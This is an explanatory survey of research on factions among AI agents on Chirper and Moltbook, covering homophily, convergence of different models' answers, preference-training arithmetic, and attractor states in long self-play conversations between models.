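# Shared underlying models and the formation of factions among AI agents

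## What an agent is made of, and how groups among agents could arise

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, chooses actions as well as words. It can search the web, edit a file or post a message without a person approving each step. Since 2023, such agents have had their own social networks, where many thousands of accounts write to one another. Most of these accounts run on a handful of model families, each a set of related models from one developer, such as Claude from Anthropic, GPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google or Qwen from Alibaba. A population of agents that runs on one or a few models is called a monoculture.

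Human communities of this size tend to divide into camps. Agents might do the same, or their common origin might keep them to the same themes and style whoever they talk to. If groups do appear, it is far from obvious whether they reflect the underlying model, the character an owner wrote for each agent, or the agents' interactions since then. Much of the evidence comes from two platforms.

### Chirper and Moltbook

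Alex Taylor and Stephan Minos opened Chirper, a Twitter-style network for AI agents, on 23 April 2023, according to the newsletter article *SOCIAL MEDIA FOR AI BOTS*. A human user writes a short description of a character and can then only watch. The platform repeatedly prompts the agent to choose from a list of actions. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents*, list these as posting, replying, liking and disliking, following and unfollowing, searching posts or the web, and fetching trending posts. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, counted about 75,000 agents and more than 140 million posts in the year to April 2024. It is unclear which models wrote those posts. In May 2023 the developers told Li, Yang and Zhao (2023), who studied the site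 in *Are you in a Masquerade?*, that it ran on ChatGPT. Fadaei and colleagues report that the operators moved to open-source models around July and in practice used a large pool of variants. They also name Claude 3.7 as the main model of the period, which cannot be right, because Anthropic released it in February 2025, ten months after their data end.

Moltbook looks more like Reddit. The American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta agreed to buy it on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Agents post, comment and vote in topical forums called submolts. The German broadcaster DW found assistants sharing affectionate complaints about their human users in one submolt, m/blesstheirhearts. Owners create their agents elsewhere, usually with an open-source program called OpenClaw, and send them a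 link to join. Owners therefore choose which model their agent uses. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) reports that some agents run on Claude, and others on GPT-4 or open-source models.

Moltbook's size depends on what one counts. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the site claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents when Meta bought it. Garcia (2026), with Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin, found about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. Yee and Koh had 90,704 in the first three weeks. It is also uncertain how many of the accounts are agents in the full sense. The firm Wiz discovered a security hole that implied weak or absent checks on whether a person or a program was operating an account. For this reason, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) make no claims in *Let There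 Be Claws* about who is behind a post. CNBC, in TechRadar's summary, found that posts seemed to follow explicit human direction for each interaction.

### The parts of one agent

Every post begins with a call to the underlying model, the trained language model that generates the agent's text. A program around the model assembles a text, sends it to the model, and carries out the action the model returns. The call doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so the model retains nothing from it and starts the next call from whatever text it then receives. Anything that makes one agent different from another on the same model must therefore be in that text. Two agents with the same model, the same instructions and no past would differ only by chance, because the software normally draws each next word at random from the probabilities the model assigns.

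The most deliberate source of difference is the persona prompt, a written description of character, interests and tone that accompanies every task. On Chirper it averages 192 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a long paragraph. Hashemi and Macy also found that 4,805 of 32,000 agents had no persona prompt from their creators, which makes them a useful comparison group. The persona prompt visibly affects what agents write. When Li, Yang and Zhao extracted five keywords from each text, 58% of Chirper posts shared at least one with the account's self-description, against 10% for human accounts on Twitter and 33% for older kinds of bots. On Moltbook the persona prompt is usually a file called SOUL.md. OpenClaw supplies a default text for it, so an agent whose owner leaves the file unchanged has no character of its own.

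An agent also needs software that schedules the model, gives it tools and stores its notes. On Chirper, the platform provides this software for every agent. It wraps each agent's description in the same instruction to act autonomously and build relationships, and at each decision it offers a small set of candidates, such as an account to follow or some recent posts to like. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) explains. The software is an easily overlooked cause of similarities and differences among agents. If it shows them all the same popular posts, they will write about the same things for a reason that has little to do with their models, while showing each agent more of what it liked last week can make their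 topics diverge.

The remaining component is interaction history, which includes what the agent has read and written and the replies it has received, as far as any of it still reaches the model. A quarrel that no note records has no effect on the agent's next post. According to Fadaei and colleagues, Chirper keeps short summaries of whether earlier encounters with another agent went well or badly, but does not store full conversations. Both 2026 studies of Chirper describe a limited memory, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) includes a comparison table that marks Chirper's agents as having none. Moltbook agents can keep more, in files, but many have had little to keep. Price and colleagues found that in the first twelve days, the median account's visible activity lasted two and a half minutes from first action to last. Their crawl missed replies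 to comments and everything past the hundredth comment on a post, so the true figure is somewhat higher, but it would have to be far higher for past contact to shape the typical account.

### Clusters, factions and how to measure likeness

Most of the studies compare texts by embedding similarity. A separate, smaller language model turns each text into a list of numbers, 384 of them in the version that Hashemi and Macy used, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of 384 dimensions. Texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity of texts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

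cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. In two dimensions, the arrows (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart and score 0.71. Values for real posts are usually lower. Li, Yang and Zhao compared each account's posts with one another and got a mean of 0.453 for agents on Chirper and 0.321 for human Twitter users, so the agents repeated themselves more.

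Such figures depend heavily on whether one averages the arrows before or after comparing them. On Moltbook, Li, Li and Zhou averaged all the arrows of each day into one and found consecutive days almost identical, with similarities close to 1. When they compared single posts across days, similarity was low. Both results are correct. Suppose that every arrow has length 1 and that any two posts, from the same day or different days, have a similarity of 0.1 on average. Each day's average arrow is then only about 0.32 long, because the posts mostly cancel out. The dot product of two daily averages is still 0.1, and dividing it by their two lengths gives a cosine similarity of about 1. A population's average can therefore stay nearly the same from day to day while its members write about very different things. Embeddings also respond strongly to subject matter, so an attack on a proposal and a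 defence of it may come out close together.

A cluster is a set of agents whose texts are more alike, or whose ties are denser, than those of the rest, whatever the cause. Its members need not form a group in the everyday sense. The largest cluster that Yee and Koh found on Moltbook contains 84,822 of their 90,704 agents, which share a marginal place in the network and hardly do anything. Price and colleagues found a tighter cluster by linking two accounts whenever both had posted in the same submolt. Among the hundred best-connected accounts, fourteen promote the cryptocurrency Nano and are nearly all linked to one another. This pattern could come from a party with a shared cause or from one person running fourteen accounts with one set of instructions, and co-posting data cannot distinguish the two.

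A cluster of agents is a faction only if its members treat insiders and outsiders differently, and keep doing so. The clearest evidence would be members responding differently to the same post depending on whether an insider or an outsider wrote it. Weaker evidence would be votes, replies or follows that favour fellow members more than shared subjects explain, and that still favour them when the subject changes. Much of this evidence is unavailable on Moltbook, where the public interface shows how many votes a post received but not who cast them. Studies of the platform can therefore find clusters far more easily than factions, even if factions were common.

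### What averaging can and cannot do

Suppose agents do influence one another. How much division could that create? Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a simple model of opinion change in 1990 that gives a feel for the answer. Each agent i has a starting position s_i, a number on some scale, and in every round it mixes that starting position with the current positions of its neighbours:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − λ) s_i + λ · (mean of the neighbours' x(t))

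The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent ignores everyone else, and as λ approaches 1 it keeps almost nothing of its own. The comparison with language-model agents is loose but makes some sense. The underlying model and the persona prompt enter every call, as s enters every round. Other agents' words arrive through the interaction history, and λ represents how strongly they influence the agent. The illustration below uses invented values of λ, and no agent's writing can be reduced to one number.

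Take two agents that hear only each other, starting at 0 and 1. Subtract one agent's equation from the other's and the gap d between them obeys

d(t+1) = (1 − λ) d(0) − λ d(t)

which settles where both sides stop changing, at

d = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) · d(0)

With λ = 0.1, the final gap is 0.82 of the starting gap, and the agents settle at 0.09 and 0.91. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.33 of the starting gap, and they settle at one third and two thirds. So even agents that give half of their attention to each other never fully agree, because each keeps giving weight to its own starting position.

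In larger networks the range of positions can only narrow or stay the same, because every new position is an average of positions already inside the starting range. Averaging can still change how positions are spaced within that range. Suppose four agents start at 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the first two talk only to each other, the last two do the same, and λ is 0.5. They end near 0.13, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.87. The fairly even spread has become two clusters, and the gap in the middle has grown from 0.2 to 0.47, although the extremes have moved closer together. If agents differ to begin with, an existing pattern of who talks to whom is enough to sharpen a cluster.

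This gives some rough predictions. A shared underlying model should bring the agents' starting positions closer together, leaving fewer differences for groups to form around. If all the starting positions are identical, no agent moves, whatever the ties between them. Persona prompts should push the positions apart again, and groups based on those prompts should be visible before the agents have had much contact. If agents end up further apart than any two of them started, or if copies with identical instructions divide, averaging alone cannot explain the result.

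One candidate is a reward for coordination. When agents gain by matching their partners, they have reason to repeat an accidental early match, and conventions can arise this way even among identical agents. Another candidate is rejection of outsiders. In the two-agent case, a negative weight can represent rejection by making each agent move away from the other. At λ = −0.5, the formula gives a final gap three times the starting one. Here too, a gap of exactly zero stays zero, so copies of one model would need some chance difference, such as the random choice of words, before rejection could drive them apart.

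The Friedkin–Johnsen model also omits change that happens without influence from other agents, which matters for language models. In the model, an agent that talks to nobody stays at s forever. Real language models may drift by themselves, settling into a favourite subject or manner over a long conversation. If all copies drift to the same place, the population becomes more uniform even though no agent has influenced another.

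### Why watching the agents rarely settles the cause

Connected agents are often more alike than unconnected ones, a pattern sociologists call homophily. It can arise through selection, where agents that are already alike form ties, or through influence, where agents become more alike through contact. Suppose two Chirper agents follow each other and both write about cats. Their owners may each have described a cat lover, and the agents then found each other through the search function. Or only one owner may have done so, and the other agent began writing about cats after the two connected. A snapshot of the network would look the same in either case.

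Following the agents over time helps only somewhat. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that selection and influence are in general impossible to separate by observation when a trait the researcher cannot see affects both whom people befriend and how they later behave. Suppose A and B became connected because they share such a trait. Their posts this week are each imperfect evidence of it, so using both predicts A's posts next week better than using A's alone, even if A never reads B's. In an ordinary regression, this looks like influence. To avoid this error, a researcher must measure the trait, make strong assumptions about it, or run an experiment that assigns contacts at random.

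For AI agents, the underlying model is an obvious candidate for the unseen trait. It shapes what an agent writes, may shape whom the agent chooses to follow, and can change overnight for every agent that uses it when a developer issues a new version. The controls in the Chirper study by Fadaei and colleagues could miss such a change. Their regression accounts for each agent's constant habits and for any shock that hits all agents in the same week, but not for a switch that reaches only the agents on one model in Chirper's pool. If those agents also tended to follow one another, the switch would look like contagion. Fadaei and colleagues add an estimate with instrumental variables, a technique meant to correct for this kind of bias, but it works only if the instruments have no connection with the hidden trait.

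Nobody can make the correction from Moltbook's public archive, because it does not record which model runs an agent. Yee and Koh treat this as a basic constraint on what they can measure. A single label per account would not quite solve the problem, since an owner who runs the software can presumably change the model and keep the name. If Claude agents and GPT agents had sorted themselves into separate submolts in the first week, the archive would show clusters, homophily and distinct vocabularies, but not the cause. Li, Li and Zhou have a similar problem. They find that agents mostly keep to their own course whatever their contacts write, and they attribute this to the agents' "underlying model or initial prompt". Their data cannot separate the two, which would require agents whose model and persona the researcher has set independently.

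## How similar different models' answers are

The simplest way to see what an underlying model contributes is to give many models the same request, with no persona prompt or history, and compare their answers. The request has to be open-ended, with many good answers, because any two competent models will agree on a factual question such as the capital of France. If models from different developers answer open-ended requests alike, a platform whose owners choose among ten models starts with less variety than ten dissimilar models would provide.

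### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They started with 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and used another model to select the 26,070 that allow several good answers. For the main measurements they chose 100 of these, which people checked to make sure they were open-ended. One request is for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, and another is for a metaphor involving time. They tested more than 70 models, and the main results cover 25 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that keep a normal amount of randomness in word choice.

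Each model tended to give similar answers when it received the same request repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues took a model's 50 answers to a request and averaged the embedding similarity across all pairs. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a version of Qwen and 0.81 with GPT-4o. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models gave identical mottos, though both were Qwen models.

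Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the models can still be told apart. For each request, they pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, took the 50 most similar to one another, and counted the models that produced them. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. The average was about eight, which they read as strong convergence, but the number needs an upper reference point too. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated one from a random draw of 50 answers. Each model has about a 12.5% chance of being absent from such a draw, so on average it contains about 25 × 0.875, or 22, models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, which suggests that the models still differ in recognisable ways.

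### One river and a long tail

In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 25 models' metaphors about time in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

That description is inaccurate. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found that a two-dimensional plot keeps only 25–41% of the variation in such data, depending on the topic. Three clustering methods, applied to many more dimensions, all found more than two clusters. They also had a language model record what each answer compares time to, which avoids using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The shares add up to more than 100% because an answer can contain several comparisons. The original team also shared 2,150 answers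 from 43 models with them. A river appeared in 90.2% of those answers and weaving in 3.3%.

One metaphor, the river, dominates the models' answers, and many others appear rarely. This corrects the earlier picture of two camps but hardly makes the models look more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept only the new answers that used a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%.

Answers about time are also unusually similar. Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics and estimated the share of answers to each that expressed the most common idea. The share was 68% for time and 72% for change, but 24% for food and 23% for nature. A population of agents might therefore sound uniform on one subject and fairly varied on another, even when the models are the same.

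### Similar compared with what

Embedding similarity has no natural point at which two texts count as saying the same thing. The 0.8 threshold is a convention that nobody has calibrated against human judgments for requests like these. Whether models' answers seem unusually similar therefore depends on what they are compared with. Jiang and colleagues offer pairs of answers to different requests, which they call a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs have a median similarity of 0.11, and that only about one in 2,000 passes 0.8. Because these pairs share neither a subject nor a vocabulary, any answers that stay on one topic would look convergent by comparison, whether people or models wrote them.

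A more demanding comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in the original team's data in two ways. Pairs found by clustering answers to 50 requests had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. For 15 requests, they used a language model to label the main idea of each answer. Pairs with different labels had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8.

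The choice of baseline greatly affects how strong the similarity looks. Suppose that 61 out of 100 pairs of answers to one request score above 0.8, roughly the share that Jiang and colleagues found when they used min-p, a word-sampling method designed to increase variety. One would expect only 0.05 pairs in 100 to score that high if the answers were to unrelated requests, so 61 is about 1,200 times that baseline. But one would expect 20 to 32 if the answers gave different ideas for the same request, and 61 is only two to three times that.

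One can also ask how many of the 100 pairs must share an idea. Let p be that share, and f the fraction of different-idea pairs that pass the threshold. Even if every same-idea pair passes, the total cannot exceed p + (1 − p) f, so

p ≥ (0.61 − f) / (1 − f)

If pairs of answers with different ideas scored as low as answers to unrelated requests, f would be about 0.0005, and at least 61% of the pairs would have to repeat an idea. That minimum falls to 51% if f is 0.20 and to 43% if f is 0.32, which is still a good deal of repetition. The calculation is rough because the 61% comes from answers by the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models.

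A score for a single pair is even less informative. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a random pair with a shared idea outscores a random pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time. The different-idea baseline may also hide some convergence, because it consists of text by models, and any style they all share would raise it. Only human answers to the same requests could settle how much of the similarity is specific to models. People might also use the river comparison, which goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They argue that the published evidence does not establish the hivemind effect, but explicitly leave open whether it is real.

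### People, newer models and other wordings

Researchers have compared models with people on more artificial tasks. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven developers. In one test, participants list unusual uses for an object such as a fork or a pair of trousers. The average similarity between two models' lists was 0.54, compared with 0.26 between two people's. In another, participants name ten words that are as unrelated as possible, so all answers are the same length. The average similarity was 0.34 for models and 0.18 for people. The people did not score clearly higher on individual originality, so the difference is mostly in how much the answers overlap. This is better evidence for convergence than the time metaphor, although listing uses for a fork is quite different from writing a post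 on a social network.

Models from different developers also don't appear to be growing apart. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, comparing only models from different developers that came out at about the same time. On the unusual-uses test, average similarity rose from about 0.50 in the earliest group of releases to above 0.60 in the latest. On the 100 everyday requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it rose only slightly, from about 0.66 to just under 0.68. The trend was upward in all 1,000 of their random selections of models. However, they collected only one answer per model for each request and have not yet tested whether changes in answer length explain part of the rise, so the small increase on the everyday requests deserves little weight.

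Changing the prompt's wording has a larger effect. Jiang and colleagues had found that min-p left most of the repetition in place, and concluded that developers should also change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure is little evidence about other remedies. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, and all five raised measured diversity. The most effective one described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It lowered the average similarity across all answers from about 0.66 to 0.56, and the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to 34%. The number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so some of the gain may be in phrasing rather than ideas.

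The same data allow a comparison that matters more for agents: how close two copies of one model are, relative to two different models. Over all pairs in the 15-model pool, counting each answer paired with itself, the average similarity under the plain wording is 0.659. One fifteenth of those pairs lie within a single model, where the average is 0.809. The average between different models must then be

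(0.659 − 0.809/15) / (14/15) ≈ 0.65

Leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself barely changes the within-model figure, which becomes 0.805. Copies of one model therefore gave noticeably more similar answers than different models did, about 0.81 against 0.65, even though most of the models may have used the same few ideas. The models come only from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and some pairs of different models share a developer, so the 0.65 figure does not measure the distance between model families.

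### Why models from different developers would agree

Any stage of training could make different chat models' answers similar. Pre-training on a very large collection of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.

Overlapping training text is the most obvious possible cause, since developers draw on much the same internet and the same human metaphors. Direct evidence is thin because most developers do not publish their data. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data as a possibility but did not test it. In at least one case, a habit has been traced to specific documents. Language models that write fiction use lighthouses and a character called Elias unusually often, and Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in the data used after pre-training,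 according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). If several developers' data contain stories like these, their models would share the habit without any contact, but a finding about one model does not show that they do.

If shared data and design largely determined how similar models' answers are, models from one developer should be especially alike. Wenger and Kenett compared five of Meta's Llama models on the unusual-uses test and found an average similarity of 0.559, against 0.555 for unrelated models. This hints that whatever makes models alike is common across companies. With only five models, however, the test had almost no power to detect a difference, and most of the Llama pairs were somewhat more alike than the unrelated models, but a few outliers lowered the average.

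Preference training has more evidence behind it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour text that sounds familiar, even when it is no better. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal ratings for correctness, and checked whether the answer that a base model finds more probable also got the higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to. In their model, the reward for answer y to request x is

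r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π(y | x)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer, π(y | x) is its probability under the base model, and α is the extra weight that raters give to typical text. (The formula omits a noise term.) They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Preference training also has a setting β that holds the new model close to the base model. Among answers of equal quality, the best policy under this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

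π(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability toward answers that were already common. As an invented example, suppose that a base model compares time to a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 20%, and that γ is 3. Cubing these shares and rescaling them to total 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%, which shows how a moderate preference can become an almost fixed answer.

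The same arithmetic shows that preference training makes different models more alike only where their base models already lean the same way. If two developers start from base models with identical shares, preference training raises the chance that their models choose the same metaphor from 38% to 64%. If the second base model instead prefers the thief, with the shares for river and thief exchanged, the chance of a match falls from 34% to 27%. When base models lean differently, preference training makes each model more repetitive and moves them further apart. So it can explain similarity between developers' models only in combination with overlapping text or some other common source.

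Some of the narrowing happens earlier than this account implies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through the stages after pre-training. Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity when it learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Instruct lost 38% at that stage and more of what remained during preference training. The two are hard to compare directly because Instruct started from Think, which had already narrowed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that the stage of greatest loss varies between models, and that some models' output is more varied than the text it should resemble.

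The early loss of diversity in Think may come from training on other models' output. Two "teacher" models wrote its example answers, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* finds the loss consistent with how uniform their writing is. If many developers train on answers from the same few teachers, their models would pick up the same style. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the GPT and Qwen models, which were unusually close to models outside their own families. Shared teachers are a plausible cause with little direct support, because none of these studies compared models with and without a common teacher. Patel and colleagues also say their method cannot account for such hidden relationships.

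Models can still give rarer answers after training. *Verbalized Sampling* elicits more of them by asking a model for several answers and a probability for each. This increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with a plain request.

### From single answers to a population of agents

These measurements give a rough starting similarity for agents, the position s in the averaging model, before anyone has written a persona prompt for them. Copies of one model start close together. Different models start somewhat further apart but often produce many of the same ideas. An agent on Chirper or Moltbook rarely faces the same request as every other agent. It reads a feed and decides what to write about, under instructions that may push it well away from the model's usual answer. Two agents that would answer a set question similarly may therefore not choose the same subject.

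The models in these experiments also never read one another's answers. When models do talk to one another at length, the outcome tends to differ from model to model.

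## Where long conversations between models settle

When two language models talk for dozens of turns without a task, they often end up on similar topics or talking in a similar manner, whatever the opening line was. Researchers call such a topic or manner an attractor, after the mathematical term for a state that a system approaches from many starting points. They study attractors in self-play, where both speakers are copies of one model, and in mixed-play, where the speakers are different models. If each model's copies drift toward a different attractor, the agents on a forum could split into factions by model even if they began with similar ideas.

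### "Spiritual bliss" in Claude, and what replaced it

The best-known attractor appears in the system card of Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Researchers connected two copies and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. Effusive thanks followed, then spiritual and poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations (Anthropic gives no exact figure) had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space that stood for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training.

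The vocabulary was highly uniform. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one conversation. Some of the other averages are misleading. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but a single conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total.

Kyle Fish of Anthropic says in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* (2025) that he had expected such endings to need much more steering. But when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks and before any spiritual stage. In automated audits, where the model had a specific task or role, it reached bliss within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. One of these began with hidden servers and cryptocurrency and ended in one-word lines from Zen Buddhism.

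Newer Claude models settle on different topics. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic had each of several models hold 200 conversations of 30 turns with itself, using variants of an instruction to act freely. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Opus 4.6 most often discussed how far the exchange was a performance (46%), and Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50%).

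The way conversations ended also changed. In 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations, the ending was bliss, meaning here long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity signs and festive emoji. This happened in none from the 4.5 generation onward. In most conversations by Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the messages shrank to single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's, the copies stayed coherent but kept returning to their inability to stop.

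Part of the change in topics depends on how one labels them. Mythos Preview's "uncertainty" is mostly about its own experience, and it typically opens by asking how the other copy feels, so a reader could well label the topic consciousness instead. Giving each conversation a single main topic also lowers the count for consciousness. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of the card, puts it at only about 35% for Opus 4 on Anthropic's chart, although nearly all of that model's conversations had touched on it in the 2025 test. But the differences in manner are too large for relabelling to explain. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, while Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2. Knowing that an agent runs on Claude is therefore not enough to predict where its long conversations would settle, and a new version could change the outcome for every agent that adopts it.

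### Models from other developers

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous researcher aryaj, working under Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, describes the habits of models from several developers. The researcher told each model to be a helpful assistant, then had two copies of it talk for 30 turns from each of five openings that invited them to talk freely. Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way whatever the opening. Two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design things. In one conversation, they wrote numbered versions of a "Growth Contract" for career planning and asked each other for details of a job, though neither had one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 examined whether their self-descriptions were honest, said goodbye and then sent blank messages. Grok's conversations turned into what aryaj calls word salad.

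Instructions changed the models' subject more easily than their way of discussing it. Two copies of GPT-5.2 that were asked to talk about climbing began normally, then compared difficulty grades between gyms, and finished by repeating two slogans about grades. aryaj then wrote a prompt that banned frameworks, version numbers, code and the model's other habits. In an open conversation, the copies were building a branching decision procedure by turn 22 despite the ban. When given both the ban and the climbing topic, the copies stayed on climbing in three conversations but analysed each slip as a chain of causes. These are only a few unscored transcripts, but they suggest that a persona prompt could keep an agent on a subject while the underlying model shapes how the agent treats it.

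To find where attractors come from, aryaj ran the same experiment on Olmo, an open model with public checkpoints (versions saved during training). Early in the stage where Olmo learns to imitate example answers, its copies repeated lists of safety policies with ever longer strings of postscripts. At step 6,000 of that stage, all five conversations ended up repeating the same text word for word. After preference training, the conversations varied again and included web programming tutorials and fantasy stories. In the version trained to reason at length, a further stage of reinforcement learning first produced conversations about physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five had become meditative one-line exchanges. The finished Olmo models had no single attractor. Training after the base-model stage clearly changes where conversations go, and it can add variety as well as remove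 it. With five conversations per checkpoint, though, the details could easily be chance.

Models from companies other than Anthropic also reach bliss. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message self-play dialogues with seven models, generally five dialogues per model, from an open-ended prompt and the opening "Hello!". A judge model assigned the dialogues to six phases, and the last two, spiritual convergence and compression into symbols, counted as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

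Sonnet 4.5 is in the first group, although Anthropic found that bliss disappeared with the 4.5 generation. Both results could be right, because the two teams used different prompts and definitions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues could count a quiet exchange of symbols as bliss, while Anthropic looked for capital letters and celebration and listed the collapse into emoji separately. Their percentages are therefore not comparable.

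Lopez-Sola and colleagues also plotted the messages by their embeddings. The end points of each model's dialogues formed a cluster, and the clusters overlapped somewhat. The overlap is unsurprising, since models from four developers end in a similar meditative style. An attractor can therefore make agents from different model families more alike, as well as more distinct.

### Debates among copies of one model

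*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) replaced free talk with debates on 20 controversial topics, from zoos and school uniforms to the death penalty. The prompt places two agents in an online discussion forum and assigns them opposing beliefs about a proposal. After a neutral opening, they debate for 20 turns. The main comparison covers seven models, with Claude Opus 4.5 added in shorter self-play conversations.

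Ko and Geiping turned each response into an embedding of 384 numbers. Because responses about zoos would otherwise cluster together whoever wrote them, they subtracted the average embedding of all responses on the same topic:

x_i = e_i − (mean of e_j over all responses j on that topic)

The embedding of response i is e_i, and its topic-centred version is x_i. The end point of a debate is its final response. On a two-dimensional plot, the models' average paths start in the same region and separate over the turns.

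To measure the separation in all 384 dimensions, Ko and Geiping defined a basin separation score. A basin, in this usage, is the region where a model's self-play debates end. Let W(A) be the mean squared distance of model A's end points from their centre μ_A, and let D(A,B) be the mean squared distance over all pairs of an end point from A and one from B. The score is

S(A) = D(A,B) / W(A), for the model B with the smallest D(A,B)

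It ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret values above 1 as evidence that every model is separate from its nearest neighbour. However, the score can never fall below 1, because

D(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + |μ_A − μ_B|²

Two models with the same centre and spread would both score 2, although nothing separates them. The range from 1.50 to 4.08 is therefore weak evidence on its own.

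The distance between the centres is more informative, and one can recover it from the published numbers. Nemotron has W = 0.375. Its nearest neighbour is Gemini Flash, with W = 0.072, and a score of 1.50 means that D is 0.562. The squared distance between their centres is then

0.562 − 0.375 − 0.072 = 0.115

If the two models had the same centre, and each contributed one end point for each of the 20 topics, chance would produce a squared distance of about (0.375 + 0.072)/20, or 0.022. The observed value is five times that. This rough calculation supports the claim that models differ on average, even for the model with the lowest score.

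Debates on different topics ended closer together than they had begun for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but further apart for the other five models. Those five may drift in a recognisable direction, but their debates do not converge on a single point.

Ko and Geiping tested whether the clusters come from the debate format or from luck. When they removed the opposing roles and called both agents discussants, the models still moved apart from a common starting point. They also repeated some of the debates three times with different random seeds, and the repeats ended in comparable regions. A different embedding model gave a similar pattern.

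A language model scored each turn from 0 to 1 for various traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.331, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.116. Anthropic found the same habit when it let Haiku talk freely, so it probably comes from the model rather than from one particular prompt. Grok 4.1 rebutted the most and agreed the least. Nemotron was very intense and agreed often.

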